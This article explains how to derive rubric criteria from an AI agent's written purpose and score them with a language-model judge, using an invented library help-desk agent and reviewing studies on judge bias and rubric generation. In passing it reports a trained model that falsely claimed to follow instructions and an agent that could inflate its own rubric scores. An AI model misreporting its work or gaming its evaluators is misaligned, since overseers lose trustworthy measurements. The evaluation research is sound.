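# Turning a written purpose into measurable sub-goals with a language-model judge

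## What does it take to measure behaviour against a written purpose?

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out tasks for people, such as answering messages, searching databases and booking rooms. Its developers usually describe its purpose in a sentence or two of ordinary language. This description gives a reader a fair idea of good work, but it can't be counted or averaged. To measure how well the agent serves its purpose, someone has to break the description into smaller questions that can be answered from a record of the agent's behaviour. Developers now give much of that work to a language model, called a judge. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, call this practice the dominant way of evaluating language models.

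The procedure has four steps:

1. Someone writes the statement of purpose.
2. Someone derives criteria from it. A criterion is one measurable sub-goal, worded so that a record of behaviour can show whether the agent met it. The whole set of criteria, with any weights and scoring rules, is the rubric.
3. A judge reads the trajectory, which is the record of what the agent did (its messages, its calls to other programs, the results and the final output), and decides how far it meets each criterion.
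4. A rule combines the verdicts into a score.

A judge can also skip the criteria and give one overall rating, called a holistic score. This is quicker, but if the rating is low, the developers have to guess what went wrong.

In an invented example, a public library runs a help-desk agent that chats with patrons, searches the catalogue, can open loan records and can send a ticket to the staff. Its purpose is to "help patrons find what they need, protect their privacy, and pass difficult cases to staff". Someone derives criteria from this purpose, such as whether the agent told one patron what another had borrowed. A judge checks each conversation against the criteria, and the library gets a score at the end of the week.

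A person, a language model or a mix of the two can carry out the four steps. A librarian could write the purpose, draft the criteria and read every conversation herself, or she could give any of these jobs to a language model. That model may be the one the agent runs on or a different one. Combining the verdicts is mostly arithmetic, though a model can also read the verdicts and write an overall assessment.

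The division of labour matters because a model that misreads the purpose in one job can repeat the mistake in the next. Suppose the agent's model takes "difficult cases" to mean technically difficult ones. If the same model drafts the criteria and judges the conversations, it may well write a criterion about technical questions, hand over the technical questions and award full marks, while a patron distressed by a debt-collection letter gets a link to the page on fines. A librarian doing any of those jobs could have noticed the misreading.

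Bloom, an evaluation tool from Anthropic, shows how much of an evaluation models can carry out. A researcher describes a behaviour in writing. Models then analyse the description, invent situations that might bring the behaviour out, simulate the user and the tools while the tested model responds, and score the transcripts. In its announcement of the tool, Anthropic describes one judge model that scores each transcript and a "meta-judge" that analyses the whole batch. One of the summary figures is the share of conversations whose score passes a threshold. Bloom's models also supply the situations, which the four steps assume already exist. The choice of situations matters because a help desk tested only with questions about opening hours would get a perfect privacy score even if it handled personal data badly.

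### Goals, questions and metrics

Software engineers developed a version of this procedure long before language models could take part in it. According to Queen Mary University of London's *Measurement Frameworks and Standards*, many software measurement programmes had failed because their objectives were poorly defined or did not exist. Software projects offer many things to count, such as lines of code, defects and staff hours. In *The Goal Question Metric Approach*, Basili, Caldiera and Rombach argue that without a goal nobody can tell which of these counts to use or how to interpret them. Their method, which began with the study of defects in projects at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, therefore starts with a goal, then sets questions that characterise it, and then identifies the data that would answer each question.

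In their worked example, the goal is to improve the timeliness of change requests (requests to alter a running system) from the project manager's viewpoint. One question is how fast the process is now, and its metrics are the average cycle time, the standard deviation and the percentage of cases beyond an upper limit. Another question is whether performance is improving, which the team answers by dividing the current average by a baseline average and by asking the manager for a subjective rating. Such ratings are a regular part of the method. A metric may depend on the viewpoint of the person who takes it, as the readability of a text does, as long as the goal specifies whose viewpoint counts.

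The library's purpose fails that test because it names no viewpoint. A patron with an urgent question would count different cases as "difficult" than a librarian with forty tickets in the queue. Basili and colleagues would require a complete goal before anyone wrote a criterion. They also assign the roles to separate groups. Management supplies the goals, one team defines the metrics, the project team describes its working environment, and another team analyses the data. A pipeline that gives several of these roles to one model loses that separation.

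### Constructs and proxies

"Protecting privacy" is what social scientists call a construct, an abstraction that people can't observe directly and have to infer from things they can. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) use the example of socioeconomic status, for which a researcher might take income as a proxy, or observable stand-in. Income works for most people but fails for an artist with a fortune and hardly any income. Choosing the proxy and the rule that links it to the construct is called operationalisation, and every such choice relies on an assumption that may be false.

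A false assumption can do harm on a large scale. Some American health systems used software to find the patients who would gain most from extra care, and the software used past costs as a proxy for need. But patients with worse access to care had lower costs than others with the same needs. Jacobs and Wallach report, from an analysis by Obermeyer and colleagues, that Black patients made up only 18% of those selected by one such model. The library could make the same mistake on a smaller scale if it measured difficult cases by counting tickets to staff, because patrons who give up halfway leave no ticket.

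Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply this account to generative AI and distinguish four levels. The background concept is all the meanings that people attach to a word. The systematised concept is one explicit definition, with a list of observable signs. The third level is the instruments, such as guidelines, classifiers and scoring rules, and the fourth is the measurements. Their running example is text that demeans social groups. A definition might list linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, and the measurement would be the number of times these patterns occur. Linguists, members of the groups in question and paid crowdworkers would each bring something different to the counting.

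Keeping the definition separate from the instrument lets people with no technical training argue about the definition. A patron could object that privacy should cover searches as well as loans without seeing the judge's instructions. When a language model writes a finished rubric directly from the purpose, it sets the definition and much of the instrument in one step, so anyone who wants to object has to work out the definition from the wording of the criteria.

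### Reliability and validity

Two properties decide whether a score deserves trust. Reliability means that repeating the measurement gives the same result, provided the thing itself has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach recall a New York teacher whom a statistical model of teacher effectiveness gave 6 points out of 100 in one year and 96 in the next; his teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. Validity means that the score measures what it claims to measure. It comes in degrees, and Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects, which the library could check for its privacy score like this:

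| Aspect | What the library would ask |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the scores look plausible to a librarian who has read some of the conversations? |
| Content validity | Do the criteria cover all that privacy means here, and nothing else? |
| Convergent validity | Do the scores agree with an established measure, such as a privacy officer's audit? |
| Discriminant validity | Do the scores stay clear of other qualities, such as politeness? |
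| Predictive validity | Do low scores go with privacy complaints, which the rubric does not use? |
| Hypothesis validity | Do the scores bear out well-founded expectations, for instance that an agent leaks less when it cannot open loan records? |
| Consequential validity | What happens once the library acts on the scores? Does the agent start refusing patrons their own records? |

A measurement can be reliable without being valid, as a simple model of error shows. Jacobs and Wallach write the *n*th measurement of a person's height as ĥₙ = h + εₙ, where h is the true height and εₙ is a random error that averages out to zero. As the number of measurements grows, their mean approaches h. If the ruler also adds the same amount b to every reading, then ĥₙ = h + b + εₙ. The mean now approaches h + b, and taking more measurements doesn't remove b. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the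 same distinction to language-model judges, treating random error as a matter of reliability and systematic error as a matter of validity.

Repeating a judgement helps against random error. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judges compared the same pairs of answers repeatedly, and a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to match the verdict of 50 runs with 95% probability. Voting does not help against systematic error, because a judge can give the same wrong answer every time.

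Norman and colleagues found two judges that gave highly repeatable verdicts but tended to favour answers in one position. They showed judges pairs of answers in both orders and measured how far the share of wins for one position strayed from one half. For Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, the gap was 0.192, so the favoured position won about 69% of the time. The same model had the highest repeatability of any judge tested for it, 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On questions with objectively correct answers, its chance-corrected agreement with the key was only 0.289, where 0 is what guessing would give and 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a milder form of the pattern, and the other 14 judges that took both tests did not show it to that degree.

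Part of the high repeatability comes from Norman and colleagues running every judge at temperature 0, which suppresses most of the randomness in a model's output. They cite earlier work in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. The study also concerns comparisons between two answers. A judge that checks one conversation against one criterion cannot favour an answer because of its position, but it can make other consistent errors. If it counts any mention of "our staff" as a handover, it will do so in every run, and the library's figure will be stable but worthless.

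Agreement with people is not enough to show that a judge measures quality, because a judge could agree with them fairly often by attending to features that have little to do with quality. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that predictors that read only the surface form of paired answers reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public collections, including human votes.

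### Confirmation bias

Psychologists have long studied one source of systematic error. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule. To find the rule, the students wrote down other sets of three numbers, with their reasons, and after each set Wason told them whether it followed the rule. They could announce a rule once they felt highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order of magnitude".

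That rule is so general that it can mislead students. A student who suspects "numbers going up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 is told yes, and will keep being told yes as long as the tests fit the guess. Only a set that doesn't fit the guess, such as 1, 2, 3, can show that it is wrong. Six students got the rule right at the first announcement, 22 announced a wrong one and one announced none. Of the 22, 15 had not tried any set that conflicted with the reasons they had given. They had also stopped after 3.7 sets on average, compared with 8 for the successful students.

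Psychologists dispute what this shows about the students. Wetherick objected in 1962 that a set of numbers does not reveal why somebody chose it. For example, 3, 5, 7 fits "going up by two", but a student may have picked it to rule out "even numbers". Wason replied with further analyses and experiments, and *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* again proposes alternatives to the confirmation-bias account. Whatever the students' motives, tests that fit a guess still cannot show that the guess is too narrow.

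Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, reviews a wide body of work and uses the term for seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour an existing belief, an expectation or a hypothesis in hand. He distinguishes this from a lawyer's deliberate advocacy because people with the bias do not notice it. He also finds the bias in people who have no stake in the answer, so we can ask whether a language-model judge's verdicts lean towards an expected answer without assuming that the judge wants anything.

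The bias can enter the four-step pipeline at three points, the earliest being the choice of criteria. In the three studies of *Constructed Criteria*, people assigned male and female applicants to gender-stereotyped jobs. They saw no difference in the applicants' strengths, but they redefined the job to require whatever credentials the applicant of the desired gender had. When they committed to criteria before learning the applicant's gender, the discrimination disappeared. This is a good reason to settle on a rubric before anyone looks at the trajectories. However, a rubric that leaves out search histories may then continue to leave them out. Nickerson notes that people tend to fit what they see into the categories they already have, and look harder for signs that those categories are adequate than for signs of their limits.

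The bias can also enter when a judge looks for evidence. Nickerson explains this with the likelihood ratio, p(D|H)/p(D|not H), which is the probability of an observation D if the hypothesis H is true divided by its probability if H is false. Suppose a judge expects the help-desk agent to be careful with privacy and picks out the sentence "We take your privacy seriously". If 90% of careful agents write this and 85% of careless ones do too (the figures are invented), the ratio is about 1.06, so the sentence is very weak evidence that the agent is careful. A refusal to read out a husband's loans to his wife, which 80% of careful agents and 10% of careless ones might give, has a ratio of 8. A judge searching for passages that fit its expectation will find both, but will miss the conversation in which the agent did read out the loans.

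Expectations can change how people weigh the same evidence. Nickerson describes an experiment by Darley and Gross in which two groups watched the same videotape of a child taking an academic test. The group that believed the child came from a well-off home rated her abilities above her grade level, and the group that believed the opposite rated them below it. In the library, the ambiguous evidence might be the message "A colleague at the desk can help you with that", with no ticket sent. A reader who expects good work is more likely to see a handover, while one who expects bad work is more likely to see a brush-off. Finding out whether language-model judges shift in this way requires experiments on the judges, because studies of people cannot show it.

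### Two neighbouring errors

Confirmation bias, in which a judge's verdict leans toward the answer it expects, is easy to confuse with self-preference, in which a judge overrates output from itself or its model family (models from one developer that share a lineage). Self-preference depends on which model produced the output, so it cannot explain why a judge changes its verdict on the same conversation after reading that an earlier reviewer passed it. The two can also occur together, for instance when a judge recognises its own family's style and expects good work from it.

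The agent and the judge can also share an error without any favouritism. Suppose both treat loan records as public information. The agent reads out a patron's loans, and the judge passes the conversation. The judge would pass the same disclosure by a rival developer's agent, even with no expectation about the result, so hiding the author's name or the earlier verdict would not change its decision.

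*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measures bias and shared error separately. Its bias measures include how often a verdict flips when the answers swap positions. For shared error, it computes the correlation between different judges' mistakes and the gain from pooling their verdicts. A library gains little from a second judge if both judges make mistakes on the same conversations, even when neither is biased.

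## How does a language model turn a purpose into fixed criteria?

Developers often use a language model for the second of the four steps, deriving criteria from the purpose. The criteria depend heavily on what the model is shown. Some systems show it only the purpose or, for a single task, the instruction that serves as the purpose. Others add samples of behaviour, and a few show it the answer that the criteria will then score. More material makes the criteria more specific, but it also gives the behaviour being tested more influence over them.

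In most of the research, a model writes a new rubric for each instruction, such as a request for a limerick. The findings only partly apply to a library, which has one purpose and thousands of conversations, so it needs one rubric that holds for all of them. Its purpose is also vaguer than most instructions.

### Criteria from the purpose alone

*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes ReVeR, a system built from two small models. The generator reads only the user's instruction and writes criteria, and the other model judges each response against them. Before writing, the generator works out what the user wants to receive, which requirements are explicit and how binding they are, what else a competent reader would expect, and how a response could fail while looking relevant. It then labels each criterion as either a hard rule, which is an explicit requirement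 that any acceptable response must meet, or a principle, which is a quality that a response can have to varying degrees.

The generator's prompt contains five tests for each criterion, which a librarian drafting a rubric by hand could use just as well:

- Could a competent evaluator derive the criterion from the instruction or the type of task?
- Could good responses that differ in substance all meet it?
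- Would it still be useful for responses that nobody has seen yet?
- Does it pick out a real success or failure, and not just a generic quality?
- Is it necessary, and distinct from the other criteria?

Liu and Wang do not show the generator any responses because a model that compares two responses tends to write criteria about their differences. It can miss a requirement that both responses meet or both break. For example, if every help-desk conversation in a sample respected privacy, a model comparing them would be unlikely to write a privacy criterion.

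Liu and Wang compared ReVeR's criteria with rubrics that experts had written from the same instructions. On 419 chat prompts, ReVeR's rubrics matched 31.1% of the experts' criteria on average, and 37.5% of ReVeR's criteria matched one of the experts'. On 123 prompts that tested how well a response follows instructions, the figures were 47.2% and 48.3%. Two rival systems that had learned from contrasts between good and bad responses did worse on all four measures. ReVeR still missed more than half of the experts' criteria. For the prompt "how to drink water", the experts expected a response about healthy drinking habits, not the literal act, but the sample rubric in the paper includes no such criterion.

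They then trained the generator further, rewarding it whenever its rubric led the judge to score the response that people preferred above the one they had rejected. Average accuracy at picking the preferred response rose from 68.1% to 69.1%, but agreement with the experts fell on every measure. Many of the criteria that disappeared were plain requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, and generic qualities such as accuracy replaced them. This happened largely because a rubric received no reward when the two responses tied, and yes-or-no rules produce more ties than graded qualities do. Selecting criteria by how well they separate good responses from bad ones can therefore leave a developer with a rubric that covers less of the purpose.

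Criteria written from the instruction alone can also make a judge less accurate. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, choose the better of two answers to difficult questions. It was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric, but only 42.9% of the time, worse than chance, with a rubric it had written from the question alone. Shen and colleagues blame generic criteria that add noise or distract the judge. Ties may account for part of the drop, because an answer wins in their setup only if its total is strictly higher, and generic criteria will often give both answers the same total.

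The two results are compatible because ReVeR's generator had learned from 30,310 worked examples, while GPT-4o had only a prompt, and because agreeing with experts and picking the better answer are different tests. Still, a library should not simply accept the first rubric a model writes from the library's statement of purpose.

### Adding sample behaviour: AgentEval

AgentEval is closer to the library's situation because it derives criteria for a whole application. *Assessing and Verifying Task Utility in LLM-Powered Applications* (Arabzadeh, Huo and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into three roles and uses GPT-4 for all three in its experiments.

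The critic reads a description of the task and, optionally, pairs of solutions, each preferably containing one success and one failure. The pairs are included because human reviewers tend to produce criteria when they explain why they prefer one agent to another ("the first agent was faster"). The critic returns a set of criteria C = {c₁, …, cₙ}, each with a list of accepted values. For mathematics problems, one criterion is clarity, with the values "not clear" (0), "moderately clear" (1) and "very clear" (2).

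The quantifier takes one solution s and picks a value for each of the n criteria. Its output is U(s) = {Q₁(s|c₁), …, Qₙ(s|cₙ)}, where Qᵢ(s|cᵢ) is the value of s on criterion cᵢ. AgentEval has no rule for adding up these values.

The verifier checks for criteria that repeat each other, give erratic values or fail to distinguish good solutions from damaged ones, and it revises the list. The first version of AgentEval, described in *Towards better Human-Agent Alignment* (Arabzadeh, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2024), had only the critic and the quantifier.

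For the main test, the researchers took 120 problems from the hardest level of a collection of high-school competition mathematics, 20 from each of six fields. Three programs built on GPT-4 solved them. The critic proposed four criteria: clarity, efficiency, error analysis and completeness. The published table misdescribes completeness as "Quality of code in terms of efficiency and elegance". This may be a copying error, but a judge that followed the description would score code style instead of completeness.

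Showing the critic example solutions can increase or reduce the number of distinct criteria it proposes, depending on which program produced the solutions. Arabzadeh and colleagues ran the critic 50 times from the task description alone, and again with solutions from each of the three programs. They counted the criteria after merging those that differed only in wording, such as "problem complexity" and "problem difficulty". Solutions from AutoGen, a framework in which several model-driven agents work together, led to the largest number of distinct criteria. A critic given solutions that use code can propose "code efficiency", which it might never propose from the task description alone. The description alone produced more distinct criteria than adding solutions from either of the other two programs. With or without solutions, new criteria became rarer as the runs accumulated, so repeating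 the critic eventually yields a nearly complete list of what it can propose.

To test the four criteria, the researchers ran the quantifier 50 times on the 120 problems. Successful solutions scored clearly higher than failed ones on three of the criteria. The fourth, error analysis, did not separate the two groups well, which is a different fault from instability.

They measured stability on a longer list of criteria, compiled from 50 runs of the critic. They used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of repeated values divided by their mean. It was around or below 0.5 in almost all cases, which they regard as relatively small, and it stabilized after about 18 runs. However, for a criterion with a mean of 1 on a scale from 0 to 2, a coefficient of 0.5 means a standard deviation of half a point, so two runs could easily disagree about a single solution.

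In the last, adversarial check, the researchers deleted a quarter of the sentences from each solution and scored the damaged versions. The values for clarity and completeness fell, as they should, and on the longer list the quantifier rated the damaged solutions lower in most cases.

A criterion can pass both checks and still be unrelated to the purpose. The fluency of the help-desk agent's prose might be easy to score consistently, and deleting a quarter of the sentences would reduce it, but fluency isn't part of the library's purpose. The checks can also reject a criterion that matters. A student may well want a discussion of likely errors, but the checks would reject that criterion if failed solutions contained as much of it as successful ones. Arabzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that they had no human evaluation, which would be the most likely way to find such mismatches.

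### Splitting and filtering

Shen and colleagues use sample behaviour to get rid of generic criteria. They reason that different responses must differ in some respect, so a criterion that many of them meet is probably too broad. Their method, recursive rubric decomposition, has six steps:

1. A model reads the task and eight sample responses, four from GPT-4o and four from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and proposes criteria. On one benchmark it began with 7.4 on average.
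2. If more than two of the eight responses meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones.
3. A filter removes any criterion that favours responses from a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over those of GPT-4o. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that the criterion points the wrong way.
4. A language model removes criteria that largely repeat others.
5. The cycle of splitting and filtering continues until the number of rejected proposals passes a limit, which they set at 15. By the third round the rubric had grown to about 20 criteria.
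6. A formula sets the weights.

In the library, most conversations would meet the criterion "the agent answered the question". The model might split it into "the agent named a specific title" and "the agent said which branch holds it".

The weights account for overlap between criteria. Suppose a judge compares two responses using criteria with weights wₖ, and let μₖ measure how strongly criterion k tends to favour the better response. Let M be the weighted sum of the μₖ, and V the variance of the weighted sum of the criteria's errors. If each criterion is at least slightly informative and no two make perfectly correlated errors, the probability of a wrong verdict is at most exp(−M²/2V), so a good rubric makes M²/V large.

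Suppose two criteria each have a weight of 1, the same μ and the same error variance σ², and their errors have correlation ρ. Then M = 2μ and V = 2σ²(1 + ρ), so M²/V = 2μ²/(σ²(1 + ρ)). If the errors are independent (ρ = 0), this ratio is twice what a single criterion would give. As ρ approaches 1, the ratio falls toward the single-criterion value, μ²/σ², and the second criterion adds almost nothing. Shen and colleagues therefore use whitening, which corrects the weights for correlations between criteria. They can estimate these correlations without knowing which responses are better.

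They tested the method on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of answers to hard questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, and on PPE, which has about 10,200 human preferences from a public chat site. The table shows the percentage of cases in which GPT-4o picked the right answer.

| Rubric | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9 | 55.2 |
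| Written from the question and sample responses | 66.8 | 64.7 |
| Recursive decomposition, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 |
| Recursive decomposition, whitened weights | 73.3 | 73.7 |

On PPE, GPT-4o did slightly worse with a rubric based on sample responses alone than with no rubric, and only the full method improved its results. On JudgeBench, the best version of the method scored lower when GPT-4o wrote criteria only from its own responses (62.3%) than when it used only Gemini's (72.4%). A library that follows this method should probably include conversations from more than one agent.

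Steps 2 and 3 need care in a library. The filter in step 3 relies on the stronger model doing better on every valid criterion. But an agent too weak to operate the loan system can't open anyone's records, so the filter might throw out the privacy criterion because the weak agent scores best on it. The splitting rule in step 2 treats a criterion as defective if most responses meet it. That makes sense for ranking responses, which is Shen and colleagues' goal. But the library also wants to confirm that its agent follows a rule in every conversation, and for that it needs criteria that nearly all conversations meet.

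### From coarse to fine

In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also start with broad criteria and sharpen them. They produced about 110,000 questions, each with a rubric, for training models. They think a model that sees only the question tends towards "rubric drift", meaning it writes criteria that are generic, invented or a poor match for what responses contain.

The procedure has three stages. First, a model reads the question, a reference response and a set of general principles, and drafts criteria. Second, several models from different developers do the same, and a model merges the drafts, removing duplicates and resolving conflicts. This should help when one model tends to overlook something that the others don't. Third, a model compares two of the highest-scoring responses with the merged rubric and adds criteria that separate exceptional responses from excellent ones. For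 example, if the rubric already includes "Is the code correct?", the model might add a criterion about whether the code handles an unusual case in time proportional to the size of the input. For writing and medical questions, the finished rubrics contain more than 30 criteria on average.

Li and colleagues tested the rubrics by using them to train the base version of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. The model's score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, rose from 22.8 to 69.3, above the 67.2 reported for GPT-5, a model from 2025. In a more controlled comparison, they kept the questions from an earlier collection and replaced only the rubrics. The model trained with the original rubrics scored 47.7 on HealthBench, and the one trained with the new rubrics scored 62.1.

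This is good evidence that the rubrics are useful for training. It is weaker evidence that they measure a particular response fairly, because a rubric can improve a model on average while misjudging many individual cases. The third stage also poses a risk for the library. An exceptional answer to a question about opening hours might include directions, a map and next week's events. If the rubric rewards these additions, a ten-line answer will score higher than the one line the patron needed.

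### Criteria for one answer

*CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in showing the model what it will assess. Its generator reads a question q and an answer a, then writes a rubric for that pair: R(q, a) = {(d₁, C₁), …, (dₘ, Cₘ)}. Each dᵢ is a quality to assess, and each Cᵢ describes what the scores from 0 to 5 mean for that answer. If the answer skips a step, the rubric can include a criterion about that step.

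To improve an answer, a second model scores it on each criterion, explains the score, suggests an edit and rewrites the answer. GPT-5 rated 73.17% of the rewritten answers better than the originals and 6.72% worse. GPT-5 had also written the rubrics and corrections that the system learned from, so its ratings aren't an independent check.

People rated the rubrics for 240 pairs of questions and answers without knowing each rubric's source. On a five-point scale, the tailored rubrics scored 3.97 for relevance and 4.24 for coverage, compared with 3.33 and 4.03 for a fixed list of nine general qualities. Du and colleagues did not ask the raters about rubrics written from the question alone, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from seeing the answer and how much from knowing the question.

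They measured how much the rubrics change from one answer to the next. For two answers to the same question, they took the sets of words in the two rubrics' criterion names, W and W′, and computed the distance 1 − |W ∩ W′|/|W ∪ W′|, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with no word in common. The average distance was 0.37. When a model wrote two rubrics from the same question without seeing an answer, the average was 0.09.

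This sensitivity, which Du and colleagues regard as a strength, is useful for repairing a single answer but is a serious drawback for measurement. If the criteria change with each conversation, a rise from 80% in March to 85% in April may only mean that the April criteria were easier to meet. The agent could also influence its own rubric. If it apologises at length, for example, the model may write a criterion about empathy that the agent then easily meets. The library could still use such rubrics to find out what went wrong in a bad conversation, or to collect ideas for its next fixed rubric.

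### From a described behaviour to scenarios: Bloom

Anthropic's Bloom, an open-source tool released in December 2025, measures how often a behaviour occurs and how severe it is. Its models can also work from samples. According to the overview *Bloom Assess*, the first stage interprets example transcripts along with the written description of a behaviour. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) published results for four behaviours on 16 models. They found that the tool's scores correlated strongly with their hand-made labels and reliably separated ordinary models from deliberately misaligned ones.

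Anthropic explains that Bloom takes a single behaviour and generates many scenarios for it, whereas Petri, a related tool, takes scenarios from the user and scores many kinds of behaviour at once. Bloom does not break a purpose into parts, so the library would first have to pick a behaviour, such as opening borrowing records that nobody has asked about. Bloom could then generate situations that encourage the agent to do this, since such situations may be rare in ordinary conversations.

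Since the choice of scenarios affects the score, the library should compare two versions of its agent on the same scenarios.

### Four criteria for the library

Reading the library's purpose directly gives three criteria, one each for help, privacy and difficult cases. A fourth comes from asking, as ReVeR does, how a response could fail while looking relevant. Suppose the agent tells a patron that a novel is on the shelf at the branch across town, but somebody borrowed it a week ago. The conversation looks helpful, yet the patron makes a wasted trip, so the rubric needs a criterion about availability.

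| Criterion | Weight | Where the judge looks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gives the patron the item details, information or link that the patron asked for. | 3 | The patron's messages and the agent's replies |
| Every claim about availability matches the catalogue. | 2 | The catalogue results in the trajectory and the agent's replies |
| The agent opens a borrowing record only at the request of the patron it belongs to. | 3 | The agent's calls to the loan system and the messages before them |
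| The agent passes difficult cases to staff. | 2 | The patron's messages and the ticket log |

The weights add up to 10. A model could propose them, but it could not take them from the statement of purpose, which lists three aims without ranking them. The library has decided that meeting the request and leaving records closed matter most, a policy choice that somebody there should be able to defend.

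The first two criteria overlap in the way Shen and colleagues warn about. If the agent wrongly says that a book is available, a judge may decide that the agent also failed to meet the request, and the agent then loses five points out of ten for one mistake. The library can prevent this by telling the judge to assume that the agent's claims about availability are true when assessing the first criterion.

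The fourth criterion is still too vague. Two judges could disagree about which cases are difficult, and about whether "A colleague at the desk can help you with that" passes a case on. The missing viewpoint is the first thing to settle. The library decides that the staff's view counts, and the staff name four situations that they want to handle themselves. For "pass", the library chooses an action that leaves a trace. The new wording is:

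> If the patron disputes a charge, mentions trouble paying, asks to speak to a person, or still has no answer after two catalogue searches, the agent sends a ticket to staff before the conversation ends.

A judge can check this against the record. The patron distressed by a debt-collection letter now counts as a difficult case if she mentions that she can't pay, and the polite sentence about a colleague doesn't count without a ticket. However, a hard case outside the four situations no longer counts as difficult.

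### What "fixed" requires

Before the judge scores the first conversation, the library should record the wording of the criteria, their weights, the evidence rules and a version number. The experiments on hiring showed that people who commit to criteria in advance are less able to adjust them to get the result they want. A model may read sample conversations while it drafts the rubric, but the library should not then score those same conversations.

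The library has to store the wording of the criteria as well as the prompt that produced it, because the same model can give different criteria when it runs again, as happened across the 50 runs of AgentEval's critic. The weights have to be recorded before the results are in, because afterwards anyone can find weights that make the agent look better.

Evidence rules determine what counts as proof that the agent met a criterion. Two rubrics with nearly the same criterion can give different results if their evidence rules differ. In an example from Liu and Wang, an instruction required the letter p to appear at least 15 times. One response contained it 16 times and the other 13. Their judge counted the letters with a short program and ranked the first response higher in all six runs. A rival judge with nearly the same criterion did not count them, and ranked the second response higher every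 time.

A judge can follow Liu and Wang's rules. It should base any verdict about something countable on a program's output, and it should fail a response if there isn't enough evidence that the response met a hard rule. Liu and Wang also found a reason not to rely on the agent's own account. After they trained a model with scores from the rival judge, 56 of its 541 responses to a set of test instructions ended by explicitly claiming to have followed the instructions, up from one before training. The model followed the instructions less well than it had before training.

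The library's rules could therefore look like this:

- For availability, compare the agent's claim with the catalogue result in the trajectory, because today's catalogue may have changed since the conversation.
- For borrowing records, check the calls to the loan system, and ignore any statement by the agent that it protects privacy.
- For difficult cases, look for a ticket in the log.
- If a conversation contains no difficult case, mark the fourth criterion as "not applicable".

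The version number covers all of this and should change whenever any part does, even by a single word. The staff will probably want changes, because people often revise their criteria once they have read some outputs. If they add a fifth situation to the list of difficult cases in June, the library should issue version 2 and rescore the earlier conversations before comparing June with May.

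## Do the criteria capture what the purpose means?

The library now has four criteria that a judge can check against the record, but the rubric can still fail to capture the purpose in four ways.

The rubric may be missing a criterion. Suppose a couple share a library account, and the agent greets the husband with "Are you still looking for books on divorce?" because his wife searched for them yesterday. The agent still gets full marks for privacy, because the rubric covers borrowing records but not searches, and the agent opened no borrowing record.

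A criterion may be irrelevant to the purpose. If a model adds "The agent suggests at least three titles" to the rubric, the agent loses points whenever a patron asks for one particular cookbook and gets only that book. An irrelevant criterion is easier to find than a missing one, because anyone who reads the rubric can ask what the criterion is for.

A criterion may measure a substitute for the real aim. The library replaced "passes difficult cases to staff" with "sends a ticket", because a ticket leaves a record. But a ticket that reads "Patron needs help", with no name or description, also meets the criterion, and the staff can do nothing with it.

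Finally, the rubric may settle a conflict between two aims in a way nobody chose. For example, a man asks what his wife has borrowed. The agent loses three points on the privacy criterion if it reads him the list from her record, and three points on the first criterion if it refuses, because it has not given him the information he asked for. The rubric therefore penalizes a leak and a proper refusal equally. The library chose those weights while considering each aim separately. It can fix this case by not applying the first criterion to requests that the agent has to refuse.

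### Ambiguity collapse

Some of these failures start with an ambiguous word. Privacy, for example, can mean that patrons control who gets their information, that information stays within the setting where they gave it, or that nobody watches them. Under the last meaning, the agent should not keep search histories at all. A model that writes a criterion about permission to open records is probably using the first meaning, and the staff may never hear about the others.

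Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) call this ambiguity collapse in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*. It happens when a model settles on one of several legitimate readings of a term, so that people never get to argue about the choice. They distinguish ambiguous words, which have several separate meanings, from vague words, which have one meaning with no clear boundary. "Harmful" is ambiguous because it can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, while "tall" is vague. "Difficult" in the library's purpose is both. It could mean technically difficult or distressing, and even after the staff choose "distressing", somebody has to decide how upset a patron must be.

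Models tend to pick one interpretation because their training rewards confident answers and because the task often demands a single label. In 2023 an Iowa school district had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts", and it asked ChatGPT about the books instead of reviewing each one by hand. The Bible is a borderline case because it has passages that come close to such depictions, and a yes-or-no answer hides that.

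Choosing how to interpret a purpose often means choosing between values, but the result can look like a finding of fact. When a manager asks a model for the "most qualified" applicant and gets a name, the model may have put productivity above teamwork, or the reverse, while the manager may believe it applied no such preference. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this normative smuggling.

Defining the terms in a rubric deals with ambiguity but leaves some vagueness, so the judge still has to decide borderline cases. Using several models does not solve this problem. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an experiment in which independently trained judges applied Anthropic's written principles for its models and disagreed in 85% of scenarios about what benefits humanity. The researchers who ran the experiment proposed tighter rules to remove the disagreement, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues think it is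 useful because it reveals a question on which reasonable people differ, which agreement among the judges would have hidden.

They argue from examples and do not measure how often ambiguity collapse does harm. They also accept that a model often has to choose one reading to be useful. This is certainly true of a rubric, since nobody can score a conversation against three definitions of privacy at once. But the library can control who chooses the reading and whether the choice is recorded.

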